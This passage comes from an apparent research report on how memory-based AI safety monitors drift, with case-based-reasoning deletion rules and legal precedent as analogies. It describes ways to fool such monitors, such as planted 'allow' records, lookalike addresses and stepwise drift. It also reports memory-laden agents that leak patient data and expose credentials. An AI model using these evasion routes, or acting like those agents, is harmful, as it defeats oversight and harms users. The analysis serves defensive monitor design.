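Class-RAG avoids the first of these biases by always retrieving two safe and two unsafe examples. Membrane's paired records serve a similar purpose. When Choi and colleagues tested Membrane without paired learning, false blocks rose from 3.5% to 15.3% on HarmBench's chat requests and from 6.3% to 26.2% on AgentHarm, a set of tasks for agents that use tools. The extra blocking didn't improve safety, because missed harm also rose by two to three percentage points.

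Repetition is the other part of the problem. Agents do a lot of routine work, so their histories are full of near-duplicates, as *Beyond RAG for Agent Memory* (2026) points out. *MemX* (2026) gives an example from a memory system for AI assistants, using stores of up to 1,014 records. When the system didn't remove near-duplicates from the results, the top five matches for questions about procedures were all versions of the same template.

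If the office agent from the earlier examples emails a financial report to the company's accountants every working day, the store will hold about 250 correct "allow" records after a year. Suppose the agent then proposes to send the report to an address that differs from the accountants' by one letter. All 16 nearest neighbours may well be records of the routine email, in which case the monitor allows the new one by a unanimous vote. The store also holds a case in which someone caught a lookalike address, which might have been among the 16 a year earlier but now ranks too low to be included.

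Those 16 votes are one judgment repeated 16 times, which also weakens the protection that voting gives against scattered errors. A language model reading the records may similarly mistake repetition for independent evidence. Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, notes that repetition can crowd out other evidence, inflate confidence or pass for stronger evidence, though it can also reinforce a correct answer. Removing near-duplicates therefore won't always help. *Finding the Right Balance* (2026) cites conflicting findings on whether more varied search results help the models that read them. It would make sense for a monitor to distinguish twelve reviewers who independently reached the same verdict from one verdict that the system copied twelve times.

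A store can grow without producing more false blocks. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* describes a memory that discards redundant rules, keeps at most four for each type of attack and consults at most two per request. Refusals of harmless prompts did not increase as the memory grew. However, its rules came from streams of attack prompts, so there were few chances for a harmless prompt to produce a mistaken rule.

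### What happened when Membrane kept learning

The poisoning tests described earlier used a copy of Membrane's store, frozen after the bad records were added. Choi and colleagues also let the system learn while it was running, with no attacker tampering with its lessons. They prepared the store with five kinds of jailbreak, then sent it a stream of requests based on a new, sixth kind. Half the requests were harmful and half were harmless counterparts. The guard judged each request before the system learned from it, and a separate AI reviewer supplied the feedback without seeing the correct labels. They ran 12 such streams, six on each benchmark, each in several random orders.

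Missed harm fell on all 12 streams and false blocks rose on 11. Averaging the six streams on each benchmark gives:

| | Missed harm, frozen store | Missed harm, after learning | False blocks, frozen store | False blocks, after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (chat requests) | 23.5% | 12.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| AgentHarm (agent tasks) | 43.6% | 20.0% | 6.4% | 13.8% |

The biggest change came on AgentHarm with an attack that rewrites harmful requests in persuasive language. Missed harm dropped from 73.9% to 34.5%, while false blocks rose from 5.1% to 17.0%.

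Choi and colleagues see this as a lightly prepared, permissive guard moving towards the balance it would have had with fuller preparation. The final rates partly support this reading, since they are close to those of the fully prepared system. Learning improved the combined score, which weights harmful and harmless requests equally, on every stream, though one gain was too small to be sure of.

Equal importance is a generous assumption, though. The invented agent from the previous section takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. At the rates from the persuasion stream, learning would let the monitor catch about four more harmful actions a day, but it would also wrongly block roughly 1,190 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the four actions are, but few operators would call it a clear improvement.

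The streams were also easier to learn from than real traffic. Each harmful request came with a harmless twin, which the system used to write both halves of a record. An operator seeing a new attack would have no such twin, and Choi and colleagues leave generating one during live use to future work. Given how much false blocks rose without paired learning, live learning might produce more of them than these results suggest. The quality of the AI reviewer made little difference, at least on HarmBench, where replacing its feedback with the correct labels changed the combined score by at most 1.6 points.

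### False lessons from harmless behaviour

SED can learn restrictive rules without an attacker, because its judge sometimes misclassifies legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful. Noor and Jiang call this self-poisoning. Their examples of such actions include adding an internal colleague, summarising a restricted channel for someone entitled to read it, and making a legitimate change to a data field.

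They observed this but did not measure how often it happens. It isn't inevitable, since the clean version of SED in their main experiment still completed all 50 legitimate membership tasks. But even rare mistakes could matter, because harmless sessions vastly outnumber attacks in most workplaces. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 harmless sessions a day and suffers one real attack a week. If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless sessions, SED gets 35 false lessons a week and one true one.

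Those figures are invented, and SED merges overlapping rules, so 35 false lessons might produce fewer than 35 new rules. But SED keeps nothing from sessions it classifies as harmless, so if the judge gets the next similar request right, that adds nothing to the store to counter the bad rule.

### The same questions, asked of a longer memory

Most of the evidence so far comes from systems that learn explicit lessons. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ordinary history is enough to make an agent less safe. The study is the most carefully designed of its kind, but it covers office assistants and coding agents, so its results bear on monitors only indirectly.

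Counting violations over time isn't enough to show that a growing memory causes them. In one experiment, an email agent processed 1,867 messages from an Enron mailbox, covering January 2000 to August 2001. Its violations mounted up over the months, but so did those of an agent with no memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues used the same 40 test questions throughout to separate the effect of memory from the effect of the incoming emails. They built a memory from the first 200 interactions in a stream, froze it and asked the questions, then did the same with the first 400, the first 600 and so on. The same model also answered every question with no memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had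 retrieved.

Researchers tested eight memory designs on the Enron emails and on two artificial streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. For most designs, violations became more common as the memory grew. Designs that searched broadly across the whole history reached violation rates of about 30% to 50% on the artificial streams, while a design that favoured recent interactions mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. The upward trend largely persisted when the researchers shuffled the interactions, which suggests that the amount of stored material mattered more than its order. However, one design, which organises memory as a tree, improved substantially after a full shuffle.

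These percentages come from harmless questions on which at least one design had already failed in a trial run, so they do not estimate how often a deployed agent would misbehave. The rates were lower on randomly chosen questions but showed the same upward trend.

Some of the failures were leaks, such as an assistant using one patient's records in a reply to another. A monitor that outputs only "allow" or "block" can't fail in that way, but it could rely on outdated information, another common cause of failure, or on an overly broad summary. In one case, the agent had stored emails about severance pay of £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another. Its memory condensed these into a range for "European staff", and the agent then told a third employee to expect £20,000. A monitor that condenses its records could similarly turn two correct decisions, to let a contract go to a lawyer and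 an invoice go to an accountant, into a general permission to send financial documents to outside advisers.

The coding agents failed differently. In one example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, an agent writes a health-check script for a user and saves a note on how to run it. Weeks later the user asks for the health check again, and the agent follows its note and exposes login credentials. The experiment used 20 requests of this kind and varied the amount of unrelated, harmless material in the agent's memory from none to 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

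Violations increased with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform, though the size of the effect varied. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10% on one platform (two of 20 requests) and 30% on the other (six of 20). No agent pointed out the danger. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that a long memory dilutes safety instructions and that routine talk of configurations makes credentials seem ordinary. Their results fit both explanations but can't distinguish between them. Either effect would matter more for a monitor that reads its whole memory before every verdict than for one that reads three or four retrieved records.

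Better feedback doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of decline. In *TAME*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) let agents learn from harmless tasks in science, mathematics, coding and tool use, and told them truthfully after each task whether their answer was correct. They then froze the memory and tested the agents on safety, privacy, truthfulness and related qualities. With GPT-5.2 and one popular memory method, the share of acceptable responses in the tool-use tests fell from 75.8% to 58.1% after 500 harmless tasks. With the same model and a different method, the share in the science tests rose from 71.4% to 78.2%.

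The drift was uneven, but Cheng and colleagues' explanation for the declines is persuasive. The feedback covered only whether an answer was correct, so the memory could accumulate shortcuts that reached the right answer unsafely. An operator who keeps whichever verdicts drew no complaint would run a similar risk, because people often don't complain about harms the monitor missed.

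## Which old records should be removed, and what is lost with them?

A monitor that never deletes records gradually accumulates repeats, copied errors and verdicts that no longer match the operator's policy. Deleting some of these can help, but a record that looks useless may be the only one covering a rare harm. Researchers in case-based reasoning devised several deletion rules long before language models existed, and some of those rules delete the records that others protect.

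### Why a larger library can perform worse

The original worry about large libraries was slow search. Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, discuss the swamping problem, in which searching a large library takes more time than the retrieved cases save. Faster search has made this less pressing, but a larger library can also reduce accuracy.

Lu and colleagues kept CaseLaw's store at 40,000 records and varied the share that had near-duplicates. As that share rose from zero to 75%, the F1 score fell from 83.8 to 69.5. The most repetitive store still held 17,240 distinct groups of cases, yet it did worse than a store of 5,000 records, which scored 72.3 in their test of store size. The near-duplicates probably crowded more informative cases out of the vote, as the routine emails to the accountants did in the earlier example.

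So an operator has good reason to delete records. Choosing which ones is hard, because how often a monitor uses a record is a poor guide to what the monitor would lose without it.

### Coverage and reachability

Smyth and Keane define the coverage of a stored case as the set of problems it can solve. The reachability of a problem is the set of stored cases that can solve it. Nobody can list every future problem, so they treat the library itself as a sample and ask which stored cases could solve which others:

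Coverage(c) = all cases in the library that c can solve

Reachable(c) = all cases in the library that can solve c

For a monitor, "solve" can mean that the record is similar enough to count and has the right label. The invented library below belongs to the office agent from earlier examples. For simplicity, the agent's monitor copies the label of the single nearest record. Each record has its own similarity threshold, as in CaseLaw, so record A can cover record B without B covering A.

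| Record | Label | Covers | Reachable from | Kind | Times used this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Monthly accounts sent to the accountants | allow | A, B, C | A | pivotal | 240 |
| B. Single invoice sent to the accountants | allow | B | A, B | auxiliary | 55 |
| C. Monthly accounts sent to a client's lawyer | allow | C, D | A, C | spanning | 9 |
| D. Contract sent to a client's lawyer | allow | D, E | C, D, E | support | 30 |
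| E. Revised contract sent to the same lawyer | allow | D, E | D, E | support | 26 |
| F. Monthly accounts sent to a lookalike of the accountants' address | block | F | F | pivotal | 0 |

A pivotal case is one that no other case can solve, so deleting it always reduces coverage. The pivotal cases here are A and F. A closely resembles F but has the wrong label, so it doesn't cover F.

An auxiliary case adds nothing because another case covers everything it does and more, as A does for B. Support cases come in groups with identical coverage, so one from each group is enough. A spanning case links areas that other cases already cover. C is redundant only while A and at least one of D and E remain.

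Smyth and Keane's rule, footprint deletion, removes auxiliary cases first, then support cases, then spanning cases, and pivotal cases only when nothing else is left. Within a group, it can first delete the case that the most other cases can solve. In this library it would delete B, then D, then C. Records A, E and F would remain and still cover all six.

A rule based on disuse would start with F. So would one based on age, if the lookalike incident happened before the others. One common formula that Smyth and Keane discuss is

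utility = (frequency of use × average saving) − cost of matching.

F's frequency is zero, so its utility is negative no matter how much damage it might prevent. If F were removed, the next email to the lookalike address would match A, and the monitor would allow it.

That formula came from systems that store past solutions only to save time. These systems can still solve any problem from first principles, so a bad deletion makes them slower but no less capable. A monitor that decides by a vote among its stored examples has no comparable alternative when useful examples are deleted.

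Smyth and Keane tested the rules on a small system for valuing houses. Its 50 initial cases could solve all 160 test problems. The system then learned new cases up to a limit of 75, after which it had to delete an old case for each one it added. Footprint deletion kept competence, the share of problems the system could solve, at 100%. Random deletion reduced it to 86% and deletion by utility to 80%. Although deletion by utility seems more principled, it did worse than random deletion in this test, probably because it singled out rarely used cases.

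They also varied the size limit. The original library contained 20 pivotal cases, 5 auxiliary cases and 25 support cases in seven groups. The 20 pivotal cases and one from each support group, 27 in total, were enough to solve everything. When the limit was just over 25 cases, footprint deletion preserved about 90% of the system's competence, compared with about 60% for the other two rules.

The method depends on the library resembling the problems that will arrive, as Smyth and Keane acknowledge. An attacker who invents new abuses breaks that assumption. Coverage also counts every case equally. If the office monitor had room for only two records, a rule that deleted the pivotal case with the least coverage would remove F, because A covers three cases and E covers two. The original method doesn't weight cases by the harm at stake, so an operator would have to add that.

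The method also assumes that the stored answers are right. An attacker could plant a false "allow" record for a new kind of harm in an empty part of the store. No other record would reach it, so the method would class it as pivotal and delete it last.

### Removing records that disagree with their neighbours

An older technique removes isolated records because they look like mistakes. Wilson (1972), in *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, proposed comparing each labelled example with its three nearest neighbours and removing it if most of them have a different label. The system then classifies each new case by its single nearest neighbour among the remaining examples.

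Wilson's procedure is a sensible way to clean up scattered labelling errors. Suppose someone had mistakenly labelled record B, the single invoice, as "block". Its three nearest neighbours would probably be A, C and F, two of which are labelled "allow", so the procedure would correctly remove B. Wilson found that in many problems the edited examples bring the error rate close to the lowest any classifier could achieve, even when there are few examples.

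In the current library, though, the procedure would delete only F, the correct example of a rare harm. F's nearest neighbours are A, B and C, which also concern accounts and invoices and are all labelled "allow". The other five records would stay, because F is the only "block" record and can't outvote two "allow" neighbours.

If there were a second example of the lookalike trick, the first would still be removed. Each would have the other and two "allow" records as its three neighbours, so the procedure would remove both. With three close examples, each would have two "block" records among its three neighbours, and all of them would stay. A new harm therefore has to appear about three times before its records survive this kind of cleaning, which takes away much of the speed that makes a store attractive. Three planted records placed close together would also survive.

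Footprint deletion and Wilson editing treat an isolated record in opposite ways, and neither method can distinguish a valuable exception from an error, so someone has to examine the case itself. For a safety monitor, it seems better to use neighbour disagreement to choose records for human review than to delete them automatically.

### A spam filter that maintained its own examples

Spam filters faced adversaries who changed tactics long before AI agents did. *A Comparison of Ensemble and Case-Base Maintenance Techniques for Handling Concept Drift* (Delany, Cunningham and Tsymbal, 2006) describes ECUE, a filter that judged each email by the three most similar ones in a store of the user's own spam and legitimate mail. ECUE is an early example of a monitor whose store has to keep up with people trying to evade it.

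ECUE edited its initial store by removing emails that caused the filter to misjudge other emails, whereas Wilson's procedure removes the examples that are themselves misjudged. In the office library, F would pass ECUE's test as long as it caused no wrong verdicts on other cases. The test might flag A instead, because A gives the wrong answer for F. Deleting A would also be a mistake, because it covers most of the routine work.

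After the initial edit, the filter added each day's misclassified emails to its store. Adding only mistakes avoids filling the store with hundreds of emails that the filter already handles correctly. Once a month, the filter reselected the features it used to compare emails, so that it could take new spam vocabulary into account. The group's earlier paper, *A Case-Based Technique for Tracking Concept Drift in Spam Filtering* (2005), found both kinds of update effective.

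The 2006 comparison tested ECUE against ensembles, groups of classifiers that vote. On four collections of 1,000 emails, each half spam, ECUE misclassified 4.4% on average and the ensembles 6.2% to 6.7%. ECUE blocked 5.8% of legitimate emails. Requiring all three neighbours to be spam before blocking an email reduced that to 2.0% but raised the overall error rate to 5.5%. Because the collections were evenly split, these figures imply that the share of spam ECUE missed rose from about 3% to 9%.

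Those tests ignored the order in which emails arrived. A second set of tests used two collections of 10,000 emails, each spanning a year. The first 1,000 emails in each trained the filter, and the rest arrived in date order. Delany and colleagues found that ECUE kept up with changes in the emails at least as well as the ensembles. The most effective ensembles dropped members that performed badly on recent mail rather than the oldest members. This is some evidence against deleting examples by age, even where old ones do go out of date.

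Unlike most safety monitors, the filter had a user who could see spam in the inbox and might find a legitimate message in the spam folder, so both kinds of error could come to light quickly.

### Deleting records by how useful they have been

Xiong and colleagues tested deletion as well as addition on their three agents. One rule deleted records that the agent had rarely retrieved, which for the intrusion detector meant no more than once in 300 tasks. Another rule, based on results, deleted a record if the detector had retrieved it at least five times and fewer than half of those tasks had turned out well.

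Both rules worked alongside selective addition, and the same evaluator that decided what to add also scored the results. The strict evaluator was again the answer key, and the weak one was a language model. For intrusion detection, the results were:

| Deletion rule | Weak evaluator: accuracy | Records left | Strict evaluator: accuracy | Records left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 1,083 | 63.3% | 860 |
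| Disuse | 59.6% | 163 | 61.8% | 148 |
| Past usefulness | 53.1% | 1,115 | 67.7% | 755 |
| Both | 53.8% | 160 | 63.5% | 82 |

Deleting records by usefulness produced 52 more correct answers on the 1,200 test cases with the strict evaluator, but 91 fewer with the weak one. With the weak evaluator, the detector did worse than the 60.3% it had scored with its original 100 records and no learning. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the language model, which they say knew too little about the task and sometimes caused helpful examples to be removed.

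The other agents also benefited from strict evaluation, but weak evaluation harmed them less consistently. Under strict evaluation, accuracy on health records rose from 38.9% to 42.7% and driving success from 50.9% to 51.8%. Under weak evaluation, driving success fell from 37.0% to 34.0%, while accuracy on health records rose slightly, from 31.4% to 32.0%.

A useful deletion rule can remove records that look relevant but don't help. In the health-records tests, the deleted and retained records were about equally similar to the new questions, but the agent's answers were much less similar to the answers stored in the deleted records than to those in the retained ones. A rule that deletes rarely used records would keep these, because the agent retrieves them often.

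In the table, the disuse rule loses between one and two percentage points and leaves a store less than a fifth of the size. But an average over 1,200 cases would barely change if the monitor began to miss one rare attack. Suppose a certain harm appears once in 1,000 cases, and the monitor retrieves its record only then. There is about a 96% chance that the harm appears at most once in 300 cases, in which case the disuse rule would delete the record in its first period. The usefulness rule would not delete the record until the monitor had retrieved it five times.

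Deleting old records may still help when the tasks change. Xiong and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups and gave the agents one group after another. On the health-record tasks, combining both rules worked better than usefulness alone, and the researchers suggest that removing unused records can steady performance after a shift. However, no group came back, so the test couldn't measure the harm of deleting records that are needed again, as a safety monitor's might be when attackers reuse an old trick.

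For a monitor, the usefulness rule also depends on which errors are noticed. Suppose a "block" record and an "allow" record each lead to seven wrong verdicts in ten uses. As in the earlier example, appeals catch 80% of the false blocks and audits catch 10% of the missed harms. In the operator's log, the "block" record would then appear right 44% of the time and the "allow" record 93% of the time. A rule that deletes records below 50% would remove only the "block" record, making the monitor more permissive even though both records were wrong equally often.

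### When a change of policy makes records wrong

Some records become wrong as soon as the operator changes the rules. Lu and colleagues tested this with 50,000 posts from Xiaohongshu. New exemptions lowered the risk level of 10,000 of them, although the posts had not changed. One exemption covers personal feelings such as regret over a lost relationship. Others cover constructive advice, legal education and factual discussion of a single person.

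They updated the labels in CaseLaw's store and left its models alone. The table gives average precision and recall over the four risk levels.

| System | Precision / recall before | Precision / recall after |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw, with relabelled records | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Language model reading an unchanged library | 64.9% / 64.9% | 54.1% / 53.8% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
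| Language model given only the written policy | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% |

Relabelling preserved nearly all of CaseLaw's performance, while the model with the unchanged library lost about 11 points. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outdated labels, because CaseLaw takes a vote and the other system has a language model read the examples. The revised policy may also have been harder to apply, since even the model that used no examples lost about four points. The most direct test would have been to run CaseLaw's vote with the old labels.

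Class-RAG's drop suggests that an editable library isn't always enough. Lu and colleagues describe its library as editable, but its classifier had also been fine-tuned, and what it learned under the old policy may have conflicted with the new one.

CaseLaw's average also hides a drop in recall for high-risk posts, which matter most, from 90.1% to 83.8%. Recall for mid-risk posts rose from 81.0% to 85.4%. One plausible cause is that newly exempted records are now close to posts that are still high-risk and count as votes for a lower level.

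Deleting the affected records would probably have been worse than relabelling them. They were still good examples of what newly exempt posts look like, and only their labels were out of date. Without a nearby record carrying the new label, the monitor would classify a newly exempt post by a vote among the remaining nearby records, many of which might describe real violations.

The experiment also had the new label for every affected post, because moderators had annotated the whole collection. In ordinary use, moderators searching for affected records can miss some. Corrected neighbours can outvote a few scattered records with old labels, but if moderators miss a whole subtopic, all 16 neighbours of a post there may still carry the old label. The monitor would then keep applying the old policy to that subtopic.

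## How does judgment by precedent drift in courts, and how far does the comparison hold?

Courts in England, the United States and other common law countries have for centuries decided new cases based on earlier ones. When a decision turns out badly, a later court narrows or overrules it, but the text stays on record. Legal scholars and economists have studied how verdicts shift under this arrangement, and several of the mechanisms they describe could also operate in a monitor's store of examples.

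### Precedent, distinguishing and overruling

A precedent is a decision that later courts must follow when the facts of a new case are the same in all the ways that matter, even if they think the earlier court got the law wrong. People rarely treat their own past decisions this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*. When they doubt an earlier decision, they reconsider it.

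The binding part of a precedent, called the ratio, is its ruling on a disputed point of law. Most cases create no precedent, because the parties agree about the law and argue only about what happened.

Courts rarely state the ratio in one sentence, so its scope can be unclear. In one case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The court held the manufacturer liable, although she had no contract with it. A later court could take that ruling to cover only drinks, anything people consume, or any article that could injure someone if carelessly made. The scope of a monitor's record is similarly unclear if it contains only "invoice email: allow".

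A court distinguishes a precedent when it declines to follow it because the new case differs in some important way. Suppose a court has ruled that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust, without paying for it, must give it back. In a later case the recipient also paid nothing, but she has since used the property as security for a loan. The court may let her keep it, but its ruling must keep every condition of the old one, add the new fact, and still support the result in the old case. Even a low-ranking court can distinguish a decision of the highest court.

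Overruling is more drastic because it removes the decision's binding force altogether. A lower court can never overrule a higher court's decision. An appeal court can sometimes overrule its own earlier decision, but usually only if it finds that decision plainly wrong.

Lawyers also distinguish precedent from analogy. A precedent covers the same situation and binds the court, whereas an analogy comes from a similar situation and can only persuade. A similarity search finds records that resemble the new case, so most of them are analogies in this sense. A voting monitor such as CaseLaw then bases its verdict on their votes, as if they were binding.

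### Priorities among reasons

The philosopher John Horty has proposed a precise account of how precedents constrain later decisions, called the reason model. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, describe it as one of the two well-known models of its kind. It treats a case as a set of factors, each of which favours one side. The court picks a winner and gives a reason, which consists of one or more of the factors on the winner's side. That decision fixes a priority:

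reason given > all the losing side's factors in that case

A later court may decide a new case either way, as long as the priority its decision sets between reasons doesn't contradict the priorities set by earlier decisions. A contradiction would mean that one reason both outweighs another and is outweighed by it.

Suppose human reviewers use this method for the office agent's emails. A known recipient is a factor for allowing an email, while financial data and details of employees' pay are factors for blocking it.

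| Case | Factors present | Verdict and reason | Priority fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monthly accounts sent to the accountants | known recipient, financial data | allow, because the recipient is known | known recipient > financial data |
| 2. Payroll file sent to the accountants | known recipient, financial data, employees' pay | block, because of employees' pay | employees' pay > known recipient |

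After case 1, the rule was that emails to known recipients could be sent. Case 2 added an exception for emails that reveal what employees earn. The second reviewer could narrow the rule this way because the first had not weighed pay details against a known recipient. But the second reviewer could not have blocked the payroll file merely for containing financial data, because the first had already settled that question.

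A third reviewer might allow a payroll file because it is encrypted, adding an exception to the exception. Each decision would be legitimate, but after enough of them the original rule might cover very little.

The order of the cases matters too. Suppose the payroll file arrives first, and the reviewer blocks it for containing financial data without mentioning pay. This sets a precedent that financial data outweighs a known recipient. When the monthly accounts arrive, the next reviewer has to block them, even if she would have allowed them had they come first. Both orders are consistent with the model, but they lead to opposite verdicts on the accounts.

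In practice, a later court interprets the earlier court's reason, whereas under the model everyone agrees on what that reason was. Critics argue that interpretation gives the later court more freedom than the model allows.

A similarity search could easily treat the second email to the accountants as a repeat of the first, but the reason model distinguishes them because of a single factor.

### Ten small steps

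A precedent can also spread to cases that the judges who set it would never have included. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh explains how in *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy that reprints part of a 2003 article. Most legal rules are vague at the edges, and observers tend to accept any decision that falls within the vague zone. One judge can therefore extend a rule from situation A to B, another from B to C, and a third from C to D, even though no judge would have extended it directly from A to D.

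Several habits make this drift easier. Judges on the same panel don't have time to fight over every detail of a colleague's draft, and academics gain little from writing about a slight mistake. A judge who sees earlier rulings on four similar situations may conclude that the rule covers everything between them, and be suspicious only of a ruling that stands apart. Judges are also used to presenting their decisions as fully within precedent, so they may convince even themselves that the rule was always that broad.

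A numerical example shows how far such steps can go. Suppose a number from 0 to 1 measures an email's sensitivity, and human reviewers have allowed an email at 0. The monitor allows a new email if it is within 0.1 of a stored "allow" record, and otherwise sends it to a person. It stores every email it allows. Ten emails then arrive at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0.

| New email | Distance from nearest stored record | Verdict if any record counts | Distance from founding case | Verdict if only the founding case counts |
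|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | allow | 0.1 | allow |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | allow | 0.2 | ask a person |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | allow | 0.5 | ask a person |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | allow | 1.0 | ask a person |

If every stored record counts as authority, each step moves the verdict by 0.1, so ten steps take it from 0 to 1.0. The verdict never gets past 0.1 if only the founding case counts, however many emails arrive.

Suppose the reviewers had also blocked an email at 1.0 at the start, and the monitor followed the nearest eligible record. The "allow" verdict would still spread as far as 0.8, because each new email would be 0.1 above one already allowed. The emails at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 would get through, although they are closer to the founding "block" than to the founding "allow".

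With those two founding cases, the result depends entirely on the order in which the emails arrive. If they arrived from 0.9 downwards, the "block" label would spread to 0.2. An email at 0.5 would be allowed in one order and blocked in the other.

Restricting authority to founding cases stops this but makes more work for people. One founding case covers a stretch 0.2 wide, so reviewers need at least five to cover the whole line. If the monitor compared emails on three such measures and required a match within 0.1 on each, reviewers would need at least 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 founding cases. Real embeddings have far more dimensions, though real cases occupy only a small part of the space. Without enough founding cases to cover that part, the monitor would have to refer many cases to people.

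A real monitor that takes a vote among 16 neighbours would usually drift more slowly, because one allowed email is rarely enough to decide the next. But an attacker could supply several emails at each step and choose their order. Political campaigns sometimes plan their progress in this way. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) cites campaigners who said openly that they planned to win by incremental steps.

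The article offers a theory of how such slides could happen but doesn't measure how often they do. Volokh calls for empirical research but warns that it would be hard, since it's often impossible to know whether a later ruling would have happened without the earlier one. The arithmetic above also shows only what repeated copying makes possible. A store could hold such a chain only if suitable cases arrived in a suitable order.

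### Following earlier courts against the evidence

Judges may also copy earlier judges even when their own evidence points the other way. Economists call this an information cascade. It begins when earlier choices are stronger evidence than anything one person could know privately, which makes copying sensible.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, explain information cascades with three people who decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has private evidence that is right more often than wrong, and each sees the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. Ann goes first and adopts because her evidence favors it. If Bob's evidence agrees, he adopts too. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.

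If Ann and Bob have both adopted, Carol can infer that Ann's evidence was favourable and that Bob's probably was. Together these outweigh her own evidence, so she adopts even if hers is unfavourable. Others therefore can't infer her evidence from her choice. The next person is in the same position Carol was in, so even a thousand more adoptions could add no information.

Suppose each person's evidence is right 70% of the time. The first two people then both choose correctly with probability 0.70 × (0.70 + 0.15) = 0.595, where 0.15 is the chance that Bob's evidence is wrong but the coin corrects him. They both choose wrongly with probability 0.30 × (0.30 + 0.35) = 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, and the process effectively starts again with the next two people. The share of cascades that settle on the wrong answer is

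0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195) = 24.7%.

That is only slightly better than the 30% error rate of one person deciding alone. If eleven people pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 8% of the time.

*Stampede to Judgment* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) applies this reasoning to appeals courts. In its model, each court has some private information about how the supreme court would interpret the law and also sees what other appeals courts have decided. As decisions accumulate, courts rely more on them and less on their own information. Daughety and Reinganum give the real example of a law whose basic provision was found constitutional by six US appeals courts before the Supreme Court struck it down. Such errors can last, because the Supreme Court rarely reviews a question on which the lower courts agree.

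Agreement among lower courts can even influence the Supreme Court. In *United States v. Tinklenberg*, a case about the right to a speedy trial, the majority gave weight to how all but one of the appeals courts had read the law. Such agreement is worth more the more independently the courts reached their views.

Talley (1999) objects in *Precedential Cascades* that cascades among courts require very restrictive conditions, partly because judges publish their reasons. Carol could see only what Ann and Bob chose, but a judge can read the arguments and facts behind an earlier ruling and tell whether it rested on a thorough analysis or on deference to someone else. This objection is strong when judges read opinions closely, but weaker when they are short of time and mostly note who won.

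Many opinions also contain little reasoning. *Is Unpublished Unequal* (Gluck, 2024) found that US federal judges resolved more than 87% of appeals over five years through unpublished opinions, which typically give only abbreviated reasons. But these opinions don't bind later courts, which limits the damage a hasty one can do.

A monitor's record that contains only a label is like Ann's choice without her evidence. Storing the reasoning helps, but only if the system worked it out from the case itself. If a language model reads three "allow" records and then writes a justification for allowing a fourth case, it may just repeat the reasoning in those records. The cascade model also assumes that each person has independent evidence, which a monitor lacks if the same language model reaches every verdict.

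### Which disputes reach a judge

Courts see only the disputes that people bring to them and fail to settle. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the parties to a lawsuit tend to settle when they agree on who would probably win, so a disproportionate share of the cases that go to trial are close. Trial verdicts are therefore a poor sample of ordinary behaviour. According to Talley, critics of the idea that judge-made law becomes efficient by itself make a similar argument, that judges who learn from a skewed sample may never find the best rule even if they are looking for it.

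But selection can also improve precedent. One theory from the 1970s holds that bad rules cause more disputes, so people challenge them more often and courts eventually replace them. Yee (2018), in *Introduction to Spin & Lattice Models in the Social Sciences*, illustrates this with a model in which precedents are of low, medium or high quality. Litigants always challenge one of the worst, and the court replaces it with a precedent of random quality. A low-quality precedent has a two-in-three chance of being replaced by a better one, and if the replacement is also low, litigants challenge it again. Nearly all the precedents end up high in quality, even though the judges choose at random.

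Precedents improve less smoothly when they affect each other. In Yee's fuller model, each ruling also changes the quality of the two neighbouring precedents, so fixing a bad rule can damage a good one beside it. Long quiet periods alternate with bursts of litigation, and some inefficiency remains. Yee acknowledges that the general theory has not produced properly testable predictions.

The theory depends on bad rulings attracting challenges. In a monitor, as in the earlier example of appeals, false blocks would attract far more challenges than missed harms. A store that keeps only the cases that users contested or reviewers found difficult will also contain too few examples of routine work.

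### Improvement and inertia

Distinguishing can make the law better even when judges do it for bad reasons. In a 2007 model by the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, judges have policy preferences and can distinguish precedents with some effort. A biased judge may introduce a distinction to get the result he wants, but the distinction still brings into the law a fact that earlier rulings ignored. Over many cases, judges' differing biases tend to cancel out while the added precision remains, so the law improves on average.

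The payroll exception is an improvement of this kind because it made the rule for known recipients more exact, whatever the reviewer's motive. But biases average out only when the judges differ. If a single language model writes every exception, its biases all push in the same direction and don't cancel out.

Evidence from real courts suggests that sharp breaks with precedent have become rarer. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Common Law Ages*, analysed 3,976,542 US opinions issued between 1800 and 2000. They measured how far each one displaced the decisions it relied on, using the formula

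D = (later cases citing only the new decision − later cases citing both it and its sources) / all relevant later cases.

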